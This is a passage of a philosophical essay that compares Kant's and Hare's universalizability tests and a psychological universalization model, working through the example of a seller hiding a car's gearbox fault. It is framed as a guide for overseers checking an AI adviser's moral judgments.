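The teleological reading looks more promising because it lets us assign purposes to instincts where there is no practice to appeal to. But if someone says that nature, or the harmony of human purposes, requires people to preserve life, the killer can answer that he isn't committed to that requirement. A marker who insists that he is has probably assumed what the test was supposed to show.

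On the practical reading, the result of the test depends largely on the killer's goal. Suppose a man is second in line for a job and considers murdering the first candidate. If his goal were simply to have this person dead, universal killing would not get in the way. But he wants the job, and in the universalized world anyone who wanted it after him would kill him. Korsgaard argues that this reasoning does not bring in an extra desire to stay alive, because wanting something includes wanting to be secure in having it, and he can't hold a job if he is dead.

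Her second argument is about the social conditions that make violence effective. If every applicant cheated in an entrance examination, the college would choose its students some other way, so cheating works only as long as most people don't do it. Likewise, if murdering rivals were the usual way to get a job, employers would change how they hired, perhaps by keeping the candidates' names secret.

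Neither argument works against revenge. An avenger has what he wants as soon as his victim dies, and he needs no security afterwards. Korsgaard rejects the idea of adding that he also wants to get away with it, because that is a separate goal, and a killer who did not mind being killed in turn would then pass the test. The case of an adult who kills a crying child to get some sleep is also hard for her. The adult is in no danger from other people who follow the same maxim, so the argument from security does not obviously apply.

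Many Kantians therefore leave convenience killing to the second check. Herman argues that it fails that check because nobody can will a world in which other people do not treat his life as a limit on what they may do. But contradictions in the will go with the wider duties, which leave leeway. If a person may sometimes decline to help, it is unclear why he may not also sometimes kill.

Kleingeld (2018), in *A Contradiction of the Right Kind*, argues convincingly that people may not act on a maxim that fails the second check, because the formula allows them to act *only* on maxims that pass. The leeway is in how they carry out a maxim that passes. She distinguishes three ways of not helping: putting aside a commitment to help others for the sake of another duty, never having taken up that commitment, and acting on a principle of never helping. Kant permits the first and condemns the other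 two.

She illustrates this with a brother and sister who are both shut away studying for medical exams and helping nobody. If an injured hiker knocked, the sister would help, but the brother would ignore the knocking and, if it bothered him, kill the hiker to stop the noise. The sister's week of not helping gives no support to acting on the brother's maxim. So for marking, a failure at either check means "may not". Korsgaard would still object that the second check classes murder as a failure of virtue, when it is an injustice that the law may use force to prevent. That objection matters for a theory of law, but much less for an overseer who wants to know whether an act is permissible.

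### Kleingeld's alternative

The practical reading places the contradiction in an agent's attempt to act within the universalized world. Kleingeld proposed a different reading in 2017 and defends it in *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation* (2023). She takes Kant's phrase "at the same time" to join two acts of will, willing the maxim as one's own and willing it as a universal law, and she places the contradiction between them. In her simplest example, someone wills that he eat chocolate and also that nobody eat chocolate. The false promiser likewise wills that he get money by a false promise and wills a law under which nobody does. In a reply to the Kant scholar Jens Timmermann, Kleingeld says that the relevant contradiction comes to light when someone reflects on what willing both things would involve. She says it should not be sought inside the imagined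 world and is not already present in the wrongdoer's will.

For the false promise, this changes almost nothing in practice. The marker still has to work out whether false promises would get anyone money if everyone made them. Korsgaard identifies the contradiction with their failure to do so, while Kleingeld thinks that failure produces the contradiction. Critics have called Kleingeld's extra contradiction superfluous, and a marker who wants only the verdict could reasonably agree.

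In the case of the refusal to help, by contrast, Kleingeld takes Kant's man to be an ordinary egoist, whose maxim is something like "I will never help others, but I will want them to help me when I need it." He can't will that and also will a world in which nobody helps anyone. The conflict comes from the content of the maxim, so the marker no longer needs a list of purposes that every will must have. But the marker must now include the wish for help in the maxim, and a man who really wants no help would have a different maxim, so the disagreement is now about the choice of maxim rather than the second check.

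Her reading also limits the evidence a marker may use to what follows necessarily and immediately from the maxim's being a law, which excludes forecasts of what people would probably do over the years. The false promise meets this standard easily. In a world where the maxim is law, everyone knows the law from the start, so lenders disbelieve borrowers without first having to be cheated for years.

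### Silence about the gearbox

Under the middle one of his three maxims, the man with the faulty car keeps quiet about a hidden fault in order to get the price of a sound car.

This maxim passes the first check on the logical reading, because saying nothing doesn't depend on any practice and everyone can do it at once. It fails on the practical reading, as it did under the rough version of the test, because buyers who expected silence would offer less. Korsgaard's entrance examination is a good model for this, since silence gets the seller a better price only as long as it is some sign that the car is sound. Buyers might also start asking questions, and then the seller would have to admit the defect or lie.

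A rough calculation shows how much he would lose. Suppose a sound car is worth £6,000, a hidden fault takes £2,000 off its value, and a fraction $f$ of cars have such a fault. Owners of sound cars have nothing to report, so they are silent too. If a fraction $s$ of the owners of faulty cars keep quiet, the share of silent sellers whose cars are faulty is

$$p = \frac{fs}{fs + (1 - f)},$$

and a buyer who knows this and goes by averages will offer a silent seller £6,000 − £2,000$p$. Let one car in four be faulty. If only a tenth of their owners keep quiet, $p$ is about 0.03 and the silent seller gets about £5,935. In the universalized world $s$ is 1, $p$ is 0.25, and he gets £5,500. If owners of sound cars began to say so, silence would give the fault away and he would get £4,000. Either way, he doesn't get the price of a sound car, so the maxim fails.

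To reach this verdict, the marker needed several facts about the market and what people in it expect:

- Hidden faults are common and costly enough to affect what a careful buyer will pay.
- Buyers can't find these faults by looking the car over or driving it.
- Buyers now take silence as a sign that a car is probably sound, and they are usually right, because most owners of faulty cars speak up.
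- In the universalized world, buyers know that silence may hide a fault.
- Buyers can respond by offering less, asking questions or going elsewhere. In a severe shortage they might pay the full price anyway.

None of these is a moral claim, so a utilitarian and a Kantian could settle them in the same way, by studying the market. In that respect the first check is close to mechanical. Someone following Kleingeld would have to be more careful. If everyone knows the law, it follows directly that silence is no longer good evidence of a sound car, but the £5,500 depends on how buyers behave.

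It is awkward that the result depends on what silence now signals. Suppose that nine in ten owners of faulty cars already keep quiet. A silent seller then gets about £5,540 today and would get £5,500 in the universalized world. He can hardly be aiming for the price of a sound car, because nobody pays it. If his goal is the going rate for a used car, universal silence costs him about £40 and the maxim more or less passes. The same silence about the same gearbox fails in an honest market. The results differ because the test is for acts that work only as exceptions, and in the dishonest market silence is no longer an exception.

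The verdict also depends on the seller's goal. If he keeps quiet only to avoid an embarrassing conversation, his silence would still achieve that if everyone kept quiet, so his maxim passes the first check, as revenge does. It would probably fail the second, because he buys things too and would find it hard to achieve much if nobody ever mentioned a hidden danger or defect.

### Forbidden, permitted, required

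An AI adviser will often tell the seller what he *ought* to do, such as "You should tell the buyer about the gearbox." The test, as described so far, sorts maxims into those he may act on and those he may not. Whether it can ever show that he must do something is a separate question.

Many Kantians, including Herman, Korsgaard and Paul Guyer, argue that Kant's test can establish positive duties. If the maxim of never helping anyone fails, they argue, then a person must adopt its contradictory, which is to help some people sometimes. Kahn has opposed this argument since *Can Positive Duties be Derived from Kant's Formula of Universal Law?* (2014), and his case is strong.

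The inference works only if everybody must hold one maxim or the other. Kahn's *Positive duties, maxim realism and the deliberative field* (2017) denies this, because people have no principles about things they have never thought about. Someone who has never heard of bulldogs has adopted neither "sometimes kick bulldogs" nor "never kick bulldogs". A defender can reply that anyone who is actually deliberating about an act must choose one of the two, but a man wondering whether to break a promise to meet a friend for chess may decide never to break promises to meet people, without deciding about other kinds of promises.

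O'Neill proposed a more careful procedure, in which the marker tests a maxim together with a contrary, meaning a maxim that cannot be universal law alongside it. If the maxim passes and the contrary fails, the maxim is required. If both pass or both fail, each is optional. In *On the Expressive Limits of Kant's Universalizability Tests*, Kahn derives a contradiction from this procedure using three mutually exclusive maxims: to become a doctor and not an engineer, to become an engineer and not a doctor, and to become a violent criminal and neither. The doctor's and engineer's maxims both pass, so comparing them makes becoming a doctor optional. The criminal's maxim fails, so comparing the doctor's maxim with it makes becoming a doctor required. The marker could avoid the contradiction by calling a maxim required only if *every* contrary fails, but there are infinitely many contraries to test.

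Kahn's *Nary an Obligatory Maxim from Kant's Universalizability Tests* also rules out the possibility that some maxims are required even though nobody could complete the testing. If these tests were the only moral standard, a person would have to act on some permissible maxim, but would not have to adopt any particular one.

The best reply, in Duindam's *Deriving Positive Duties from Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (2023), gives up the argument from opposites. Duindam agrees that rejecting a principled refusal to help does not commit anyone to helping. He proposes that at the second check a marker could ask whether someone could rationally *fail* to will a maxim as a law, as well as whether he could rationally will it. His argument relies on a rule about means: if $y$ is a necessary means to $x$, a person who wills $x$ must either will $y$ or give up $x$. Every agent has the general end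 of achieving his particular ends, and he can't give that up while remaining an agent. Other people's help is necessary to at least some of those ends, since nobody would survive infancy without it. So nobody can rationally fail to will that everyone make other people's happiness one of their ends, and each person must therefore adopt that end too.

Kahn (2024), in *On a Recent Attempt to Derive Positive Duties from Kant's Formula*, replies that the argument fails on either reading of "failing to will". The phrase could mean deliberately declining to adopt a maxim, but then the argument doesn't cover the person who never thought about helping anyone. It could also mean simply not having the maxim, but the Formula of Universal Law assesses maxims, and in this case there is none. Kahn seems to be right about the formula as Kant wrote it. Duindam may still have shown that a rational agent has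 to care about other people's happiness, but his argument relies more on the rule about means than on universalizing.

Even if Duindam's argument succeeds, it yields only duties to have certain ends. He sets aside general duties to perform particular kinds of act. He thinks an end can still require an act in a clear case, such as when someone can easily save a life without great harm to themselves. Telling a buyer about a worn gearbox is not such a clear case, so an overseer would need a further argument to get from "care about other people's happiness" to "tell this buyer".

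In most cases where the AI says someone ought to do something, the overseer can test the maxim of *not* doing it. Kahn accepts that if a person has only two options and one is forbidden, he must take the other. The seller has more than two. In an honest market he may not keep quiet to get the price of a sound car, but he could mention the gearbox, have it repaired, sell the car for parts or keep it. The test can therefore support the claim "You may not hide the fault to get the full price". The claim "You must tell the buyer" also needs the premise that he is going to sell this car, unrepaired, to someone who will otherwise assume it is sound.

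## Running Hare's test

Hare's test applies to judgments that contain the word "ought". It rests on his theory of what that word means, universal prescriptivism, which attributes two features to every moral judgment.

Moral judgments are universalizable. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), which Gale quotes in *Hare's Error*, Hare says that we contradict ourselves if we make different moral judgments about situations "which we admit to be identical in their universal descriptive properties". A universal property is one that a speaker can describe without naming an individual, so owing a debt qualifies but owing a debt to Fred Smith does not. So someone who thinks one creditor ought to sue and another ought not must accept that the two cases differ in some universal property.

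Universal principles can be very specific. In an example that Gale also quotes, Hare compares a flat ban on killing with one that makes exceptions for self-defence, adultery and executions ordered by a court. Hare considers the two bans equally universal, though the flat ban is more general, and he does not object to detail as such.

Moral judgments are also prescriptive, meaning they tell somebody to do something, as a command does. If a person agrees that he ought to do something but doesn't do it when the time comes and he is able to, he did not sincerely agree. Hare compares this to choosing a hotel. A traveller can sincerely agree that a hotel faces the sea and still not stay there, because he dislikes looking at the sea. But if he agrees that it is the *better* hotel and then picks the one across the road at the same price, he didn't mean what he said.

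Many philosophers reject this second thesis, because people often seem to know what they ought to do and fail to do it. Hare replied that such people are psychologically unable to act, or are using "ought" in a weakened sense. *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking* (Daskal 2019) cites Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, who knew of nobody else who held such a strong view. An overseer can avoid the dispute by stipulating that "ought" has Hare's strong sense during the test, but then the result applies only to people who use the word that way.

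### The creditor

Hare's main example comes from *Freedom and Reason* (1963). A owes money to B, and B owes money to C. The law allows creditors to have their debtors put in prison. Lemasters, in *Hare on Universalizability*, follows B's reasoning, which goes like this:

1. B considers the judgment that he ought to have A jailed for failing to pay.
2. If he accepts it, he must also accept that anyone in his position ought to put his debtor into prison.
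3. C is in that position, and B is the debtor. So C ought to put B into prison.
4. Since "ought" is prescriptive, B must accept "Let C put me into prison."
5. B can't sincerely accept that, because he very much wants to stay out of prison. So he has to give up the judgment he started with.

Given the facts about who owes what, the judgment B is considering logically commits him to "Let C put me into prison." He rejects this prescription because of his own inclinations. Hare argued that B, given what he wants, can't consistently hold the judgment. He did not argue that jailing A is wrong *because* B would dislike prison. That argument would derive an "ought" from an "is".

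The argument also works if C doesn't exist, because B only has to imagine a case just like the real one but with himself as the debtor. Fear of what C might do plays no part in it. The tester should ask B what he *says*, now, about a case in which he is in his victim's position. If asked what he *would* say as the victim, B can answer that this is only a hypothetical opinion and that he doesn't hold it.

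B can escape the test by saying "I will put A into prison" and making no moral claim. He can also escape it by calling it morally indifferent whether he jails A. The second escape is awkward for an overseer, because the claim about the used car, "A seller may keep silent about a hidden fault if the buyer has not asked", is a permission. Universalizability still applies to it, so a seller who accepts it must agree that other sellers may keep silent when he is the buyer. But he gives up only the right to complain about them, and doesn't have to want them to hide anything.

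The test can also be too strict. In Pigden's entry *Hare, Richard M. (1919–2002)*, written in 1996, a guilty prisoner challenges the judge to accept "Let me be imprisoned if I am in the accused's shoes!" Few judges could do so sincerely, and if one unwilling party is enough to defeat a judgment, nobody can sentence anyone. Hare's solution was to consider everyone the decision affects, including the people the prisoner would go on to rob, and choose the act with the weakest objections against it. Pigden repeats J. W. Roxbee Cox's question of whether Hare derived utilitarianism from his analysis of "ought" or assumed it to rescue the analysis.

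The result of this early version also depends on what the person running it can bring himself to accept, so the test is not mechanical. A marker who would rather go to prison than see debtors treated leniently will accept a judgment that other markers reject.

### Conditional reflection

*Moral Thinking* adds a principle that should make everybody reach the same result. Allan Gibbard named it conditional reflection, and Rabinowicz (2009) examines it in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?* Under this principle, if I fully know what I would prefer in a hypothetical case, I must now have a preference of the same strength and direction about what should happen in that case. When I imagine being in another person's position, I have to take on his character, beliefs and desires as well as his circumstances.

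Hare considered this a conceptual truth because he thought the word "I" is partly prescriptive. On his view, thinking of the person in some situation as *me* already involves favoring what that person wants.

In Rabinowicz's example, a lecturer would much prefer to cycle to his office on a fine day, but John, a student waiting for him there, wants him to come by car, which is quicker. The lecturer's preference for cycling has a strength of 4, and John's preference against it has a strength of 3.

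The lecturer imagines being John. By conditional reflection, he now has a preference of strength 3 against cycling in the case where he is the one waiting. But a moral judgment has to prescribe the same thing for both cases. So he tries extending his preference for cycling, which has a strength of 4, to the case where he is John. It outweighs the preference against cycling there, so he can prescribe cycling for both cases. If John's preference had a strength of 5, the lecturer would have to prescribe driving.

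This is the answer that preference utilitarianism gives. According to that theory, people ought to do whatever best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected, weighted by strength. If $p_i(A)$ is the strength of person $i$'s preference for an act $A$ over the alternative, and is negative when $i$ is against it, then $A$ is the better choice when

$$\sum_i p_i(A) > 0.$$

Hare's test turns a conflict between two people into a conflict within one person, who settles it as he would any conflict between his own wishes. Hare thought he had reached this result using only logic and a full knowledge of what people want.

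Suppose that a second student, Mary, is also waiting, and that her preference against cycling has a strength of 2. The sum is now 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, so the lecturer ought to drive. But under Hare's procedure he can go on prescribing cycling, because John's and Mary's preferences concern different imaginary cases and are never added together. The preference for cycling outweighs John's by 4 to 3 in the case where the lecturer is John, and Mary's by 4 to 2 in the case where he is Mary.

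Rabinowicz credits G. F. Schueler and Ingmar Persson with finding this gap. Persson suggested that the lecturer pretend not to know which of the three people he is and treat each possibility as equally likely. The expected value of cycling is then (4 − 3 − 2)/3, or −1/3, so he drives. Hare didn't want a method of moral reasoning that relies on pretending, and Rabinowicz agrees that a conclusion drawn from pretended premises would be only pretended. *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?* considers another repair, proposed by Daniel Elstein, which may be the best available. Without some repair, the test reliably gives the utilitarian answer only when two people are involved.

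### In the buyer's place

The seller of the faulty car can start with the early version of the test by asking whether he could prescribe that someone selling *him* a car keep quiet about a worn gearbox. He almost certainly couldn't, so he can't say that he ought to keep quiet. But he may not be able to say that he ought to speak up either, because as the seller he would much rather have the money. Both judgments meet an objection, as they did in the courtroom, and he has to weigh one against the other.

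In the honest market described earlier, a silent seller gets about £5,935 and a seller who mentions the fault gets £4,000. Silence therefore moves about £1,935 from the buyer to the seller. If the money matters equally to both men, it cancels out and the result depends on what else they care about. The buyer faces a breakdown and the bother of a repair, and will resent having been misled. The seller avoids an embarrassing conversation. Suppose that the money has a strength of 4 for each of them, the buyer's other objections 2 and the seller's embarrassment 1. The sum for silence is

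$$(4 + 1) - (4 + 2) = -1,$$

so he ought to tell the buyer.

The result can change with the two men's circumstances. If the seller is behind with his rent, the money may have a strength of 6 for him. If the buyer is wealthy, it may have a strength of only 1 for him. The sum is now (6 + 1) − (1 + 2) = 4, and the test favours silence. The same maxim still fails Kant's test, because the two men's finances don't affect what buyers would pay if every such seller kept quiet. The two tests therefore give different results here, even though both have been applied correctly. A utilitarian marker might object that the sum leaves out other people, such as buyers who become warier and owners of sound cars who then get less for them. The objection is fair, but including those people takes the case beyond the two-person kind for which Hare's argument works.

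Another of Hare's answers was to distinguish two levels of moral thinking. He thought people should mostly rely on simple principles they have absorbed, and use the full test to choose those principles and settle conflicts between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that a very specific principle might do the most good if everyone observed it perfectly, but that a simpler one does more good among people who deceive themselves. For example, people could easily convince themselves that a principle permitting adultery when a marriage is already breaking up applied to them. Sellers are also good at persuading themselves that they need the money. On this view, an overseer should test "Sellers ought to mention hidden faults" across car sales in general, with no exemption for hard-up sellers. The drawback is that the overseer must now predict how people would use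 and abuse the principle, as well as what they want.

The buyer's ignorance makes it unclear which of his preferences should count. At the moment of sale he wants to hand over £5,935. He also wants, in general, not to pay a sound car's price for a faulty one, but he doesn't know that the two wishes conflict. Someone who takes on his preferences exactly as they are takes on both. Hare adopted Richard Brandt's idea that a rational person tries to satisfy the preferences he would have after full exposure to logic and the facts. On that basis, only the buyer's wish not to overpay for a faulty car counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether Hare's framework justifies ignoring uninformed preferences, and suggests that people may have a higher-level preference for others to discount the wishes they hold only out of ignorance. A buyer surely has that preference about a faulty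 gearbox. But the marker has to decide whether to discount uninformed wishes before doing any arithmetic, and when someone is hiding a fact, that decision can determine the result.

### What each step rests on

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Apply the judgment to every case with the same universal properties | Logic, if universalizability is part of what "ought" means |
| Treat the judgment as a prescription | A disputed claim about what "ought" means |
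| Find out what each person wants, and how strongly | Facts about minds |
| Put different people's preferences on one scale | A disputed premise, which Hare largely took for granted |
| Acquire preferences equal to theirs | Conditional reflection, also disputed |
| Add the preferences up | A further premise, once three or more people are involved |

Mackie similarly divided universalization into three stages in his book *Ethics* (1977). The first two, judging like cases alike and imagining oneself in the other person's place, let people keep their own tastes and values, so a strong man may imagine being weak and still admire strength. The third stage rules this out, because he must also take on the weak person's tastes and ideals and look for a principle acceptable from every such point of view. Mackie thought that only the first stage was plausibly part of the meaning of moral words, so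 someone who refuses to go further may be callous but isn't misusing the language.

The test in *Moral Thinking* requires Mackie's third stage, which Hare needed to reach by logic. Gale argues that he didn't, because universalizability only requires people to treat like cases alike. A principle that always favours the worst-off passes if it favours them in every similar case, even though it doesn't give equal weight to everybody's preferences. Gale is right about universalizability taken alone, but Oliveira (2021) points out in *Fanático moral* that Hare got equal weight by combining it with conditional reflection, which requires the imagined preference to be as strong as the real one. Gale's objection therefore doesn't defeat the later argument, but it shows how heavily that argument depends on conditional reflection.

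In *Intuition and Security in Moral Philosophy*, Munzer (1984) asks why the test should count preferences at all. A religious person might judge an act by whether it is acceptable to God. That standard applies to everyone alike, and the logic of "ought" doesn't rule it out. If Munzer is right, and he seems to be, Hare relied on a moral premise of his own when he chose to count preferences.

Mackie later argued, in *Rights, utility, and universalization* (1984), that summing preferences fails to respect the separateness of persons. In a reply published that year under the same title, Hare called it "rather mysterious" that people who believe in equal concern and respect should object when utilitarians give equal interests equal weight. His reply makes equal weighting attractive, but it doesn't show that everyone who says "ought" has agreed to it. A critic could also give each person's interests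 equal weight and still deny that several small losses add up to a large one.

### The fanatic

Hare used "fanatic" for someone so devoted to an ideal that he will sacrifice anyone's interests to it, including his own. His example was a Nazi who wants to exterminate the Jews and universalizes that judgment consistently, accepting that he and his family should die too if they turn out to be Jewish.

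In *Freedom and Reason* Hare admitted that he had no logical argument against the fanatic. Oliveira explains that Hare separated "impure" fanatics, who reason badly, lack facts or fail to imagine their victims' position, from "pure" ones, who make none of these mistakes. He thought that pure fanatics were extremely rare and did most of their harm by misleading other people. This may make them less of a worry for society at large, but their judgments still pass the test.

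Hare meant conditional reflection to deal with the Nazi. If the Nazi fully represents what his victims want, he acquires preferences as strong as theirs against being killed if he were in their position, and he has to weigh these against his ideal. The ideal prevails only if his devotion to it outweighs all of these preferences, in which case Hare's theory would imply that he was right. Hare accepted this but didn't expect such a case to arise.

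The blog post *Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism* (2008) identifies the weak point. There is a difference between these two statements:

> If I were in that situation, I would want to be spared.

> I now want to be spared if I am ever in that situation.

The Nazi can accept the first and deny the second. An update to the post concedes that Hare knew the difference, and that he thought nobody could fully appreciate the first without coming to want what the second describes. But most people are in the Nazi's logical position about something. I can vividly imagine having racist preferences and still hope that, if I ever had them, somebody would frustrate them. Rabinowicz makes the same point about imagining oneself a sadist. He suggests that conditional reflection needs qualifying and may be better understood as a requirement of rationality than as a truth about concepts.

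Hare's principle is much more convincing for suffering than for ideals. It is hard to believe that someone knows what agony is like and has no wish to avoid it. So the principle may still work on fanatics who have never properly imagined what they are doing, presumably the majority. Daskal also claims less than Hare did, defending a restricted version of the argument that constrains moral judgments but does not establish utilitarianism by itself.

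### Can someone always cite a difference?

Don Locke, whose view Lemasters discusses, called universalizability trivial. He thought it meant only that cases are alike unless they are different, and any two real cases differ somehow. Locke imagined a man who claims the right to rule because he accepts the principle "Persons named Nimrod Q. Poindexter ought to rule." Locke argues that if Hare replies that a name is morally irrelevant, Hare has brought a moral opinion into what was supposed to be logic.

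Hare can respond without calling the name irrelevant, by asking Poindexter to imagine being the subject of another man with that name. If Poindexter still thinks the man ought to rule, he is a fanatic about names; otherwise, he has given up his principle. The test lets people cite any feature, as long as they are willing to let it count when somebody else has it.

This gives Hare's test an important advantage over Kant's. The maxim of the seller who tossed ten heads in a row before keeping quiet seemed to pass Kant's test because it applied too rarely to affect what buyers would pay. Under Hare's test, he has to imagine himself as the buyer, facing a seller who has just tossed ten heads, and he still overpays by £1,935. Adding details about dentists and silver estate cars doesn't help him either, because the imagined case includes them all. A seller who wants to pass has to exaggerate how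 badly he needs the money or play down what the buyer stands to lose. An overseer looking for cheating should check those estimates more closely than the maxim's wording.

Locke also doubted that anyone can occupy another person's place. His example was a white South African whom Hare would ask to imagine being black and living under white rule. Lemasters answers that the man only has to decide what he is prepared to prescribe for a case with the roles reversed, without becoming somebody else. That is enough for the creditor, but Locke's doubt has more force against the later version of the test, which requires him to represent the other person's preferences fully. Markers will often guess at those preferences, and two markers may guess differently.

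### Judgments that bind only the judge

Peter Winch argued in 1965 that some sincere moral judgments people make about what they themselves ought to do don't universalize. His example was Herman Melville's story *Billy Budd*, in which Captain Vere condemns to death a sailor whom he considers innocent. Winch decided that he could not have done this in Vere's situation, yet he did not conclude that Vere was wrong. *A Renewed Objection Of Universalisability* defends Winch, noting that many moral realists would insist that at least one of the two men had made a mistake.

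Alasdair MacIntyre gave the milder example of a pacifist who says he ought not to fight but can't condemn responsible people who do. Locke's good reply to cases like this was that we can think somebody's choice wrong without blaming him for it. But this reply doesn't work against Winch, who did not think Vere's choice was wrong.

A defender of Hare could include the agent's character among the universal properties of the situation. Then anyone in Vere's position with Vere's sense of duty ought to condemn the sailor, and anyone in that position with Winch's conscience ought not to. This saves universalizability but makes it nearly as empty as Locke said it was, since every disagreement could be put down to a difference in character. Bessemans (2012), in *Universalizability in Moral Judgments*, agrees with Winch that it matters who the agent is, but argues that Winch's own judgment is inconsistent.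 *On Moral Dilemmas* (2003) denies that the example shows that universalizability is idle, arguing that people face moral dilemmas only where moral theory has failed to supply an answer.

Even if Winch was right, his exception would rarely apply to advice. An AI that tells a man he may keep quiet about his gearbox is making a claim about what sellers may do, so it can't defend the claim as a personal one. The seller himself, though, might say, "I couldn't live with myself if I hid it." That would give him a reason to tell the buyer without making a claim about other sellers, so an overseer shouldn't mark him down for failing to universalize.

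## Scoring what would happen if everyone felt free to act

Kant's and Hare's tests both end in a verdict, but psychologists have a version that gives a number. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) wrote the question "What if everybody did that?" as a formula and compared its output with the judgments of adults and children. The formula compares consequences, which Kant tried to avoid doing, so it doesn't measure how badly a maxim contradicts itself.

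### Threshold problems

Many people think it is wrong not to vote, although one missing vote almost never changes a national election and staying at home is usually legal. Levine and colleagues looked for the reasoning behind judgments like this in what they call threshold problems, where an action harms nobody if only a few people do it but harms everybody once more than a certain number do.

The main example is a lake where a powerful new fishing hook becomes available. One person can use the hook to catch more fish without affecting anyone else's catch, but if many people use it, the fish die out.

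Most wrongs are not threshold problems. Each armed robbery does roughly as much harm as the one before, so an objector can point to the victim without imagining what would happen if everyone robbed. The first person to use the hook harms no one, so anyone who objects needs some other reason. This makes threshold problems a good place to look for evidence that people universalize.

### From two imagined worlds to a score

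The formula compares a world in which nobody does the act, because everyone feels bound not to, with a world in which everyone who wants to do it goes ahead:

$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\tau\,(U(0) - U(n)) + \beta}}$$

- $P(\text{acceptable})$ is the probability that a person judges the act acceptable.
- $n$ is the number of people who would do it if they felt free to.
- $U(n)$ is the total utility, or how well things go overall, when $n$ people do it, and $U(0)$ is the total when nobody does.
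- $\tau$ sets how strongly the difference between the two worlds affects the judgment.
- $\beta$ is a general leaning, towards "unacceptable" if it is positive and towards "acceptable" if it is negative.

Suppose the lake can support seven of the new hooks. The utilities here are invented. Let $\tau = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $U(0) = 0$. If three people want the hook, they catch more fish and nobody is worse off, so let $U(3) = 1$. The exponent is −1, and the score is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. If ten people want it, the fish die out, so let $U(10) = -4$. The exponent is 4, and the score is 1/(1 + 54.6), or about 0.02.

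A score of 0.02 means that someone who judges by universalizing will almost certainly call the act unacceptable, not that the act has a 2% chance of being acceptable. The score also depends on the two settings. With $\tau = 0.25$ the scores become 0.56 and 0.27, and with $\tau = 1$ and $\beta = 2$ even the harmless case with three people drops to 0.27. Levine and colleagues could fit these values to people's answers, but an overseer with a new kind of case has nothing to fit them to.

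### Why everyone may become a dentist

The formula counts only the people who would act if they felt free to, not the whole population. Levine and colleagues point out that society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, so a test that counted everyone would forbid dentistry. But everyone already feels free to become a dentist, and this causes no problems because most people don't want to.

This repair makes the verdict depend on other people's wishes. Using the hook is fine on a lake where nobody else wants to use it and wrong on one where everybody does, even if nobody else would actually use it on either lake. Kant's example of the borrower has a similar feature, which makes this dependence less odd than it sounds. The borrower's maxim applies only to people who believe they need money, so the number of false promises in the universalized world depends on how many people believe that.

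### What people judged

Levine and colleagues tested whether people accept this kind of reasoning by giving 130 adults 12 short stories about wrong acts and asking which of four explanations were convincing. For the threshold stories, 77% of responses accepted "because if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad", compared with 32% for unfairness, 20% for harm, and 9% for the explanation that the person could have helped more people. For stories about plain harm, such as hitting someone, 90% accepted harm as an explanation, but 52% also accepted universalization, so people seem willing to use it even when a case doesn't need it.

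People may find an explanation convincing without using it themselves, so the next experiment varied $n$ and kept the real consequences fixed. John is one of 20 holidaymakers at a lake and wants to use the new hook. In one version none of the others want to use it, and in the other they all do but have each decided against it because they worry about the fish. In both versions John knows that nobody else will use the hook, so he will do no damage by using it. Among about 600 people, 76% found John's use of the hook acceptable when the others weren't interested, and 44% did when they were.

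Participants might have inferred a local rule against the hook because the 19 other people weren't using it, which would explain the result without any universalizing. Levine and colleagues therefore ran a version in which everyone wants the hook but keeps to traditional methods out of personal commitment, and varied only whether heavy use would destroy the fish. When it would, 51% of participants accepted John's act, compared with 93% when it wouldn't. A rule inferred from the neighbours' behaviour can't explain that gap, because the neighbours behaved identically in both cases and didn't know whether heavy use would destroy the fish.

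The most important experiment for comparing the formula with Kant's test involves a tour boat. John now runs the boat and wants to use a new motor oil that will kill the fish if everybody uses it. He doesn't fish, so universal use would not stop him from reaching his goal, and on Korsgaard's practical reading his maxim passes the first check. In a separate group, 90% agreed that he would be no less likely to reach his goal if everyone used the oil. Yet acceptance fell from 71% when the fishermen weren't interested in the oil to 42% when they were. People were responding to what universal use would do to everybody, not to whether it would defeat John's plan.

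None of this shows that most people universalize. When Levine and colleagues asked the same participants about six different values of $n$, 55% called John's act acceptable every time and 18% called it unacceptable every time. Only the remaining 27% changed their answers, mostly when the number of interested people passed the threshold. The researchers fitted the formula only to this group, and it fitted well, with one pair of values for $\tau$ and $\beta$ covering two different thresholds.

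The results with children are weaker. Lawrence Kohlberg, who divided moral development into stages, thought this kind of reasoning appeared only in adults, usually after training in philosophy. Levine and colleagues told children aged 4 to 11 about Jimmy, who wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. The children were more likely to allow it if nobody else wanted a stone, and age made no detectable difference. But 143 of the 180 children who judged both a high-interest and a low-interest story gave the same answer to both. Twenty-six gave different answers in the predicted direction, and 11 in the opposite direction.

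### Jumping the queue

People who read the fishing stories were told exactly how many hooks would ruin the lake. In ordinary life they would have to work that out for themselves, and participants in later studies of queue-jumping had less help. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, asked 301 people about cutting in line at a deli, a bathroom or an airport. Someone who has dropped his soup spoon can probably go to the front for another, but someone who wants a soda can't, even if both would delay the queue equally. One measure was what would happen if people were always allowed to cut in for the reason given.

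In *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use a simple video game in which eight characters queue for water and one leaves the queue to head straight for it. They simulated the universalized world, where everyone feels free to do this, by having each character repeatedly plan the shortest route to the water around the others. Everyone gets there sooner on an open map with plenty of water, but they block each other on a map with one narrow path.

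Across 39 maps, the simulated results correlated at 0.84 with what 50 people expected to happen if everyone left the queue. Another 49 people rated how acceptable the one queue-jumper's act was. Predictions from a statistical model that combined the simulated result with the act's real effects correlated at 0.89 with these ratings, compared with 0.84 without the simulated result. Universalizing therefore improved the predictions, but most of their accuracy came from the real effects. In individual analyses, universalizing helped predict the ratings of 64% of participants, a much larger share than in the fishing study.

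The simulation may be the most useful part for an overseer, because it computed $U(n)$ without asking anyone for a moral opinion about queue-jumping. This was possible because each of the game's eight characters had one known goal, and the researchers had already chosen to add up time saved. People's own forecasts, by contrast, changed with how well the single queue-jumper happened to do on the same map.

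### What a marker would have to supply

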